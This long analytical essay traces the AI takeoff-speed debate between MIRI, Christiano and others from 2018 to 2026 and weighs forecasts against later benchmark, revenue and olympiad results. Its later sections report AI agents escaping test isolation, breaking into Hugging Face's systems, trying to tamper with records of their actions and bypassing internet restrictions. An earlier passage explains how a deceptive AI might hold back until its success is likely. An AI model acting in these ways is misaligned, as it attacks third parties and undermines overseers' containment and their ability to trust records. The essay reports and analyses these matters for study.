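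More publications might not have won people over. Christiano told AI Impacts that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's intuitions or even understood where they came from. He said that most people in effective altruism who had tried hard to understand those intuitions had also failed.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's verdict that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The goal was to find a new foundation for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Some staff were leaving, and the leadership was looking for a new plan.

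MIRI's leaders did not adopt the majority's approach. They remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and did not expect their next projects to resemble the popular ones. But the organisation was not uniform, and one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, had spent part of 2020 writing an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, including the leading ideas in prosaic alignment.

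The failure of the research programme affected what the two sides could offer a newcomer, though it is not evidence of how fast takeoff will be. In 2021, someone starting a project could choose among many machine learning experiments, while the best-known group of fast-takeoff researchers was still deciding what to do next.

### Four explanations

The gradual view could have spread through persuasion, newcomers, funding or the silence of its opponents. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things:

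| Explanation | Timing | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Views shift soon after good arguments or new evidence appear | Established researchers change their minds and can say why | People who know the same arguments shift wherever they work |
| Newcomers | The average shifts as the field grows | Few people change their minds | New groups are more gradualist than old ones |
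| Funding | Views shift after the money arrives | Few people change their minds, but gradualists get more of the jobs | The groups with the most support are the most gradualist |
| Silence | The gradual view gains ground while the other side publishes little | Undecided people drift without new evidence | People who can talk to MIRI privately shift least |

Arguments for slow takeoff clearly persuaded some people. Shah credited the two posts of February 2018 with changing his mind, and several forum readers said the same. In the survey, 69% of respondents had become less worried about the old "Superintelligence" scenario, which also suggests that individuals changed their minds, although many may have done so about something other than takeoff. But Yudkowsky and Soares knew the arguments well and were not persuaded. Persuasion also can't explain why Hanson and Christiano already expected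 a slow takeoff before 2018.

The argument that newcomers helped make slow takeoff a working assumption depends on their backgrounds. Most machine-learning researchers had never expected an abrupt takeoff, and they may not have known the arguments for one. In his 2025 survey of AI experts, Field found that 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, is central to the older case for AI risk. Field ran his survey several years after the 2018–2022 newcomers joined, but there is little reason to think that those who came from machine learning knew more.

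New groups did tend to work on machine learning, as we would expect from this explanation, but not all their members were new to the field. Shlegeris came to Redwood from MIRI, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before he worked at OpenAI or ARC. We also know of several established researchers who changed their minds, and we would expect hardly any if newcomers were the whole explanation.

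Timing is the biggest problem for the funding explanation. Hanson had argued for the gradual view in 2008, and Christiano had described a gradual version of the danger by 2014, before Open Philanthropy made any of the grants in the table. The large grants to Redwood came after Shah's change of view, the AI Impacts interviews and the survey of August 2020. MIRI is also an obvious exception to the pattern the explanation predicts for organisations, because Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of its budget and its leaders did not change their view.

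Open Philanthropy may have changed who could afford to work in the field without changing what anyone believed. In 2016, four to six more researchers at MIRI would have been a noticeable addition to a field that probably had fewer than 100 people. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for them, and seven months later it announced $30 million for OpenAI. Nobody knows what the extra researchers would have thought about takeoff or whether they would have published any of it. MIRI's slow hiring after 2017, when it had more money, suggests that finding suitable people was at least as much of an obstacle as money.

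As an explanation, the silence of fast-takeoff researchers fits the years from 2018 to 2021 well. By 2019, SoerenMind saw the lack of a proper reply as a reason to defer less to believers in fast takeoff, and Shah deliberately left whatever MIRI might have told him out of his estimates. The silence can't have started with MIRI's secrecy policy, which came nine months after Christiano's essay. MIRI had not published a full reply in those months either.

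Shlegeris's view doesn't fit this explanation well. As a MIRI researcher, he had better access than almost anyone to the private arguments for fast takeoff, yet in 2020 he still thought a gradual takeoff was about 70% likely. He is only one person, but his example suggests that the arguments would not have persuaded everyone who heard them. Silence also can't be the whole explanation, because it can help a view spread only after someone has argued for it or brought it into the field.

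### Belief and choice of work

People who work on machine learning often expect gradual takeoff. That expectation could easily be a reason they chose the work, rather than a result of their jobs or funding. A researcher who expects many intermediate systems has more reason than one who expects a sudden jump to experiment on today's models, because the results may still apply to later ones.

Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers expect a gradual takeoff, and that 40 of them choose empirical work, compared with 15 of the other 50. Then 73% of the empirical researchers expect a gradual takeoff, but only 22% of the rest do. The two groups would differ greatly even though no employer or funder had changed anyone's opinion.

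Some researchers formed their views on takeoff before they took the relevant jobs. Christiano held a gradualist view before he joined OpenAI, and Shlegeris gave his 70% estimate before Redwood opened. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers already had the intuition that safety research was most promising when it stayed close to the most advanced AI work. If that intuition came partly from expecting gradual progress, then belief in gradual takeoff was a cause of Open Philanthropy's funding as well as a possible result of it.

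Choosing a job because of a belief can also strengthen the belief. People who spend every day training slightly better models see steady progress, and most of their colleagues have made the same choice. They also have more to lose than other people if they conclude that experiments on weak systems are useless. By contrast, few people at MIRI had careers that depended on such experiments being useful. Soares, who worked there, thought that any AGI built on principles similar to those of the systems of the time would be too opaque to align.

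The success of deep learning probably influenced all of this. It attracted students to machine learning, gave Open Philanthropy a reason to get close to OpenAI, and made it more plausible that steady improvements to ordinary methods would lead to AGI. New researchers, new money and new opinions would then have arrived together even if none had caused the others.

Even in the clearest case of persuasion, the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of the researcher's surroundings. When Shah read the two posts in 2018, he was a PhD student at CHAI, which Open Philanthropy had helped to launch, and he was surrounded by people who worked on machine learning. He said the posts had changed his mind, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but we can't know whether they would have convinced him if he had been at MIRI.

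## The fast-takeoff side answers, 2021–2022

MIRI ended its long silence on takeoff in the autumn of 2021. On 14 September, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* line by line, typing comments in a chatroom as he read. Christiano joined him later that day for the first of several debates. MIRI (2021) published the exchange on 22 November, three years and nine months after the essay. It was one of about a dozen chat logs from that autumn, which MIRI left almost unedited so that readers could see how researchers argued with each other.

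Yudkowsky wrote that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and had no energy left for calm arguments. He expected that if he answered one essay in favour of slow takeoff, another would appear within three months. His reply is repetitive and often angry, but it was the kind of detailed rebuttal that SoerenMind had looked for in 2019.

### Smooth causes, abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI would come first. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. He thought that whatever happened, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to it. But he rejected Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact. He thought a small difference in technology could produce a large difference in ability, or a small difference in ability could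 produce a large difference in the world.

He thought the first link did not hold in AlphaGo's case. Most of its components came from earlier AI, but it played far above the trend for Go programs. He made a similar argument about humans. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small additions to a mind must open up a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one.

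Christiano had answered in 2018 that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently, and that Christiano had then gone back to expecting smooth progress without arguing for it. This is a fair criticism of the passage about chimpanzees, although Christiano could also appeal to the record of other technologies. The human case shows that additions like the one that set humans apart from chimpanzees are possible, but not when anyone will find one, and companies may transform the economy with less general systems first.

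Yudkowsky was most blunt about recursive self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where the neutron multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a reactor starts with a million fissions, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 leads to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a mediocre stage but thought it might last only a month or an hour.

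Christiano treated people and AI as one system. He imagined AI that made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that, the same hyperbolic pattern he expected in the economy. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and he saw no reason why it should already be able to double its abilities in ten seconds at that point. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar objection to the reactor comparison. Researchers were already using Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, so in a sense the chain reaction had started, with people doing most of the work.

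This seems to better describe a field where people use each new tool as soon as it helps. But Christiano himself thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

### An economy that stays on trend

Yudkowsky said he had never expected the leap to 3,000% annual growth described in Christiano's essay. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone in a matter of seconds, so nobody would ever record 3,000% growth.

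His main reason was regulation. He thought governments took so long to approve anything new that small amounts of cleverness no longer brought economic gains. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference if approval still took most of a year. Self-driving cars that handled 99% of road situations were almost worthless in existing cities. They might have been very valuable in new cities built around them, but he didn't expect governments to allow such cities. World output is also the sum of a huge number of activities, each with its own bottlenecks, so a big improvement in one hardly moves the total. Regulation would not slow a misaligned AI in the same way, because it would not seek approval.

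Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and that countries probably wouldn't all refuse to build them. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries tend to be remarkably consistent in their regulatory mistakes. Neither had much evidence about how governments would treat a technology that could double their economies in a few years.

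Christiano and Yudkowsky came to understand each other better on this subject. Christiano said he had mainly learned that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if someone could do so with an AI that ended the world. This removed the most obvious way to test the two views, since both men could now expect AI companies' revenues to rise fairly smoothly. It also strengthened Kokotajlo's 2020 complaint about using economic output to measure takeoff. If Yudkowsky was right about regulation, the world could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though AI had improved gradually for decades.

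Yudkowsky also said several times that his conclusion would hold even if Christiano was right about the economy. In one scenario he imagined, a persuasive language model talks voters into open borders and looser planning laws, world output doubles in four years, and then somebody builds AGI and everyone still dies. He expected catastrophe mainly because he thought that alignment was very hard and that a few years of rapid growth would not make it much easier.

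### Innovation or industry

A week later, on 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky traced much of the disagreement to two pictures of technology. Yudkowsky thought of AGI as an innovation, like the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Christiano thought of it as the product of an industry, because he thought innovations start small and have little effect, and by the time a technology matters, so many people are working on it that progress has become predictable.

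They tried this out on Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how far DeepMind had jumped ahead, and first estimated that its best program was about five or six years ahead of the trend. Then he redid the calculation with Elo ratings, which measure players' strength by their results against each other. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and something for the way DeepMind had measured the ratings, but his final best guess was about ten years.

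AI Impacts starts to call a jump a moderate discontinuity at ten years. Christiano still didn't think Go was much evidence about AGI, because hardly anyone had been spending money on Go programs before DeepMind did. His explanation is plausible, but it makes his view depend on how crowded a field is, and people can define a field broadly or narrowly. A commenter on the debate pointed out that aeroplanes were an uncrowded field in 1903, while flight in general, including balloons and airships, was not. If a small team built AGI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that few people had been working on that technique.

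Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, as digital computers and solar panels did. When people care about the field, they notice the new approach and invest in it well before it catches up, so forecasters can watch two smooth curves approach each other. He thought only very small fields or secretive private projects would produce real surprises. The commenter accepted that there would be some warning but doubted it would come many years in advance.

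Yudkowsky and Bensinger also questioned whether the history of other technologies was relevant to AI at all. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 22 September, Bensinger asked them to imagine an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person on modest hardware. He argued that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, and he couldn't see how the lengths of bridges or the sizes of ships could be evidence about it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the historical record, which includes computer science, shows how often anyone finds a single idea that beats everything before it. He added that for such a leap to come just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a second, separate unlikely coincidence. His argument supports starting with a low probability of such a leap, though someone with specific evidence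 about how minds work, as Yudkowsky believed he had, could reasonably arrive at a much higher one.

Cotra also described the disagreement in terms of the Wright brothers' first flight. Yudkowsky compared the flight to the arrival of AGI, so he expected AGI to have immediate effects. Christiano compared it to AlexNet in 2012, so he thought the world was already in the equivalent of the decades of investment that turned a flimsy prototype into an airline industry.

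### Looking for a test

Christiano wanted to bet with Yudkowsky, who had written that people convinced by slow-takeoff arguments are the sort who get caught off guard by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano thought that anyone who said such things should be willing to make predictions. Yudkowsky was reluctant because both of them would forecast the next few years by extending the same graphs. He expected trends in a particular technology to break down often, but he could not predict which graph would break next, or when. He expected trends in popular benchmarks to last longer, because people work hard to improve their scores, though the scores might stop reflecting what they were supposed to measure.

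They had more success with a test of how much a single idea can improve AI systems. Christiano said he would be surprised if, in a few years, a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computation. He expected this limit to keep shrinking as fields grew, to less than a factor of two for the most important tasks. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded the fourfold limit when it came out in 2017. Christiano checked the original paper and found that transformers had matched earlier translation systems with roughly 100 times less computation for English to German and about ten times less for English to French.

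He said this surprised him and counted as evidence against his view, as did AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he kept his prediction, because there were many other cases and he thought improvements this large were becoming rarer. Yudkowsky expected more of them. He didn't think developers would reach AGI just by making existing networks bigger, and guessed that they still needed at least one big insight and perhaps as many as four.

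By the end of these conversations, each had named some events that he would count in the other's favour:

| Event | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| A developer spends $50 billion on one model | Christiano's, slightly |
| A developer spends $10 trillion on one model | Christiano's, strongly |
| AI clearly causes 10% growth in world output in one year | Christiano's |
| A small team in a crowded field finds an idea worth ten times as much computation | Yudkowsky's |
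| AI can fully replace programmers, but total investment in improving it is still small | Yudkowsky's |
| Bigger models stop improving until a clever idea gets progress going again | Yudkowsky's |

The table favours Christiano in that people could observe the events that would support his view, although two of the three might come only shortly before AGI, if at all. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was about the last months or hours, and Christiano remarked that being credited for it would be of no use to Yudkowsky by then.

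Judging the events could also be difficult. In a later log, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program whose developers said it could learn Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI, but he had trouble working out how many frames the previous program would have needed. They eventually found one question on which their odds clearly differed, whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

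### Two years or two hours

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky's view of the technology was less extreme than it sounded. He thought AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours, but that it could also take a couple of years, close to what Christiano expected. When she asked for their odds across this range, all three agreed that an AI able to make the leap in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. They disagreed about whether the gap between the two would be more than two years.

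Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need for a takeoff might halve each year at the rate of progress at the time. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, so getting from a two-year takeoff to a two-hour one would take about thirteen halvings, or thirteen years. At that rate, the slower takeoff would be over before anyone built an AI capable of the faster one. For Yudkowsky's two-hour takeoff to happen first, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks, so that the whole change took less than two years. This disagreement is far more precise than "slow" against "fast", and it was probably the most useful result of the debate. Neither of them had data on it, because no AI in 2021 could improve itself without people.

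Christiano, who had made the best-known argument for slow takeoff, was also less sure of it than his reputation suggested. In the comments on the debate, he put the chance of a one-year doubling of world output without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined at 10–20%. He had given the same odds years earlier, so the reply had not made him doubt slow takeoff more, but others had become more certain than he was as the idea spread. By his estimate, researchers who planned only for a slow takeoff were ignoring nearly one case in three.

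Fast takeoff might also account for most of the danger. Shah's rough figures for the risk in sudden and gradual takeoffs would put its share at three-quarters. Christiano would not have accepted those figures for his own definition of fast takeoff, which didn't require it to happen in a week. But a 30% chance is too large to leave out of a plan unless nothing can be done about it.

The debate moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. One reader ran an informal poll on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median answer went from 5 to 7. Such polls are small, and the people who answer them may not be typical. Still, this shift is what we would expect if MIRI's silence had helped the gradual view to spread, because some people who had heard mostly one side changed their minds when they heard the other. Forecasters on the site Metaculus barely moved. *Yudkowsky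 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that their estimated chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, fell by about four points to 69%, which was almost exactly Christiano's own estimate.

### The arguments of 2022

The following year, researchers argued more about what takeoff speed meant for their work. Shlegeris, by then at Redwood Research, published *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* in April 2022. If takeoff is slow, he argued, AI will already be enormously important when AGI arrives. Many companies will be working on the alignment problems that affect their products, and the people who worry about extinction will be a small part of a large field. They should therefore look for problems others will neglect and ways to influence what others do. If takeoff is fast, a small community may have to solve most of the problem itself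 before AGI arrives, in a world much like today's.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives more than forty numbered reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. The best known is that people must align a dangerously powerful system on the first critical try, because they won't survive a failure. Yudkowsky also thought that somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought any AI strong enough to help with this would be very dangerous.

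Christiano answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which included a long list of agreements. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that there might be no clear alarm beforehand, and that governments could easily respond badly even if they recognised the danger. He also thought AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, so a "slow takeoff" would not necessarily leave plenty of time.

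Christiano's main objection concerned the first critical try. He thought Yudkowsky moved too easily from the claim that people get only one chance with a system that could kill them to the claim that they can't learn anything useful from weaker systems beforehand. The first claim is true almost by definition, but the second depends on how much strong and weak systems have in common, which Shah and Shlegeris had also disagreed about in 2020. Christiano expected AI to do a great deal of ordinary research, including alignment research, before any system could overpower humanity by itself. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed on this about as much as they had in September.

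Soares gave the most specific reason for thinking that lessons from weaker systems wouldn't carry over. In the summer of 2022 he described a "sharp left turn", a point at which he expected an AI's abilities to start working well across many fields at once, while whatever had kept it aligned stopped working. He again used evolution as his example. Human intelligence turned out to be good for reaching the Moon, which had nothing to do with the conditions in which it evolved. But people don't try to leave as many descendants as possible, which is what evolution selected for, and many use contraception. Soares's general explanation was that a mind with false beliefs keeps running into facts that correct it, but nothing similar corrects a mind whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

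The idea that alignment might generalise less readily than capabilities was not new at MIRI. Shah and Yudkowsky had already discussed why this might happen in the last of the 2021 logs, which deals with failures of alignment. The idea is also more about alignment than speed. An AI's abilities could broaden over two years and its alignment training could still fail to carry over, although people would have more chance to notice than if the change were faster.

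In August DeepMind's alignment team published what eight of its members thought of each point in *AGI Ruin*. They often agreed with a point as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how dangerous it made AGI, and they found his claim that a pivotal act was needed among the least convincing parts of the list. With only eight respondents, the answers are a poor measure of how many researchers expected abilities to generalise suddenly.

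Members of the team also broke the sharp left turn threat into three claims: an AI's abilities generalise to many fields, earlier alignment methods then fail, and people can't intervene to prevent this. They listed a sudden transition as optional, so a team at a leading AI company could take the threat seriously without first deciding whether takeoff would be fast.

### What is supposed to be continuous?

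The researcher Jan Kulveit proposed a broader explanation for these disagreements in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He thought many of them came from a deep intuition, which applied to much more than takeoff, about whether the world has true jumps or only steep slopes. People who expect jumps tend to divide AI systems into weak and strong, narrow and general, and those that can't deceive anyone and those that deceive perfectly. People who expect slopes look for whatever lies in between. Kulveit pointed out that someone could expect a jump in one of these areas and continuity in another without contradiction, but that in practice people's views on them were strongly correlated.

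The claims can come apart in several ways:

| What is continuous | What follows if it is | How it could fail while the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slightly weaker AI changes the world first | Rules keep AI out of the economy until a system no longer needs permission |
| Generalisation | Lessons from weaker systems mostly apply to stronger ones | One added ability lets a system work far outside its training |
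| Deception | Systems deceive badly before they deceive well | Systems that would get caught don't try |

Yudkowsky had described the last possibility in his reply to Christiano. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has no reason to act against its makers, because they would notice the other 5%. Suppose that getting caught would be ten times as bad for the AI as succeeding would be good. It should then try only if its chance of success is above about 91%. That chance could rise steadily from 50% to 90% without a single attempt, and attempts would begin only once most of them would succeed.

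Kulveit suggested that developers could watch for deception throughout training by giving a model tests that tempt it to misbehave. If the model's skill at deception grows continuously, it won't go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. The tests work best on systems that misjudge their chances of success, and less well on systems that recognise the tests. Early systems probably will misjudge their chances, so Shah had some reason to expect clumsy attempts.

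Treating these claims as a single claim can make people much too confident. Someone who gives each of the three rows a 70% probability should give all three together only 34% if they are independent. The figure approaches 70% only if they are almost perfectly correlated. A steady rise in benchmark scores or in AI companies' revenue is evidence about takeoff, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation and very weak evidence about deception. Yet a researcher who expected a gradual takeoff could easily also assume that alignment methods would generalise and that deceptive systems would reveal themselves.

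Kulveit didn't expect the intuition to change easily. He thought it came from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, and that clever people could reinterpret almost any observation to fit it. His example was Christiano and Yudkowsky, who he said had made very little progress after years of discussion. A commenter replied that, as far as they knew, the two had not discussed takeoff speeds between the 2018 essay and the 2021 debate. The logs are also a little more encouraging than Kulveit suggested, because in a few weeks Christiano doubled his estimate of the jump in Go and conceded that transformers counted against him.

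According to Kulveit, thirteen of the points in *AGI Ruin* relied heavily on a discontinuity. A reader disagreed, arguing that several of them depend only on whether AI becomes able to kill everyone before people can use AI to prevent that. If it does, a slow and smooth takeoff doesn't help much. Kulveit wanted to avoid the problem by steering towards a world in which no single AI ever becomes able to kill everyone, because other AI systems keep improving the world's defences. The reader doubted that people would give AI systems the access this required. To protect nuclear weapons from a hostile AI, for example, the armed forces might have to give a friendly one full access to the computers that control the weapons.

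## How the predictions have fared, 2023–2026

AI progress has been mostly smooth since 2022, but this is only weak evidence for the gradualists, because Yudkowsky also expected the usual graphs to keep rising for some years. If smooth progress from 2022 to 2026 was 90% likely on the gradual view and 70% likely on Yudkowsky's, someone who began at even odds should favour the gradual view by only 56% to 44%.

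### Faster, but without a jump

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes on 50% of attempts.

| Model | Date | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
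| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Both trends have steepened. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

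The trend became steeper, but there was no discontinuity. The horizon grew about 200-fold, or nearly eight doublings, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This took just under three years, compared with four and a half at the older rate, so AI was about a year and a half ahead of the old trend. Many models contributed to that lead, but even if a single model had produced all of it, the jump would have fallen far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

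Part of the acceleration probably came from a newer training method. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how models attempt problems in mathematics and programming and learn from whether their attempts succeed. Yudkowsky could count this method as one of the big insights he thought developers still needed. If so, it sped up progress without producing a jump on either measure.

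METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. One model had reached that level by spring 2026, so the measure may stop working when it would be most useful. A correction in March 2026 also lowered recent values by up to 20%. Epoch's index averages many abilities, so a jump in one might hardly show. Chan and colleagues add that companies use the most relevant systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the companies' research without outsiders noticing.

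### Growth and revenue

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output is still growing by about 3% a year, so neither doubling has happened and the test is unresolved.

AI revenue is growing much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about threefold growth a year. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on one source. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annual revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. Christiano expected general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time they could double output every year. If the two companies' combined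 revenue kept tripling annually, it would pass $10 trillion in about four years, though growth like that rarely lasts so long.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

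Christiano deserves more credit for predicting heavy investment. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program did combined. One outcome that would have favoured Yudkowsky was AI replacing programmers while investment was still small. Today's methods can hardly produce that outcome, because investment is already enormous and AI writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approves.

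Revenue and investment don't settle the wider dispute, because people who worry about a jump may expect both. The forum post *takes on takeoff* describes them as probable but not decisive, since steady growth in computing power or investment can still cause a sudden change in what AI does.

Christiano's forecast was also consistent with an ordinary economy in 2026. In the comments on his post about the olympiad bet, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he offered Yudkowsky a second bet, on growth. He gave only a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045. Four years at 10% compound to 46%, well short of a doubling.

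The world could still fail the test quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If such an explosion led to a one-year doubling of output starting in January 2028, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027 for a four-year doubling to finish first, assuming 3% growth in each of the three years before.

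### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school pupils, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to be built before the contest and follow the time limits and most other rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI developers. Yudkowsky excluded the rule that developers release the AI as open source beforehand, because he was predicting technical ability.

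Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth under his rules, at less than 4%. He thought gold was more likely because some years have several easy problems, and an AI would get four attempts.

In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. One of Christiano's readers doubted at first that OpenAI's result met the terms of the bet. Another later reported that a prediction market on the question had settled on "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Christiano had said on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped the bet would depend simply on whether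 an AI built before the contest could get a gold.

The stake was one bit of "epistemic credit". Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability, so by a simple calculation, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. A reader thought doubling the weight was far too much because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

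He had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the steady scaling of machine learning. He would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and still couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, the result should have moved him, the best-known gradualist, to somewhere between 30% and 50%.

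But he thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about crowded fields. One reader believed most deep-learning researchers would have put the probability above 16%. If so, many people could have won this bet without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

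### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a security test, each supposedly in isolation. They coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

This is close to what Shah meant by a warning shot. People noticed and survived it, and the attempt at concealment failed. It also counts against the possibility Yudkowsky raised in 2021, that a deceptive system would do nothing until it was likely to succeed. But this evidence includes only the attempts that someone discovered. In its August 2026 investigation, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. That resembles the gaming of measures in Part I of *What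 failure looks like* more than a bid for power.

Developers did respond. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that in September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access, and that OpenAI said it would pause most other work with its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that OpenAI had decided not to release a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

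Shah had expected people to notice early failures and fix them. The first part of that prediction has been fairly accurate, although Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The second part is unproven. In September, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause, an agent again got past a restriction. The repairs may have been incomplete, or they may have improved containment without changing what the agents would try to do, which is the kind of superficial fix Shah's critics had worried about. Still, delaying training and cancelling a release are expensive, and a company that only wanted to hide the problem would have had little reason to do either.

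The incidents also can't show how much time a warning gives. *takes on takeoff* lists warning time among the reasons to care about discontinuities, since a jump could leave little time between a warning and a catastrophe, or the catastrophe could come before any warning.

### Has the feedback loop started?

AI has been mediocre at improving itself for years, much longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky thought this stage might last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 and agents that could write whole files from 2025. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

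A long period of mediocre AI doesn't rule out rapid progress afterwards. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, rapid progress depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Researchers have now tried to estimate this.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, took up the question in 2025. Eth and Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause an explosion through better software alone, without more chips, and a later Forethought paper asked how quick and how big it would be. Much depends on the return to research effort, r. This is roughly the percentage by which software eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger effective workforce. If extra workers don't duplicate one another's efforts and nothing else limits them, and software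 first doubles in quality in six months, the next doublings take this long:

| Return to research, r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
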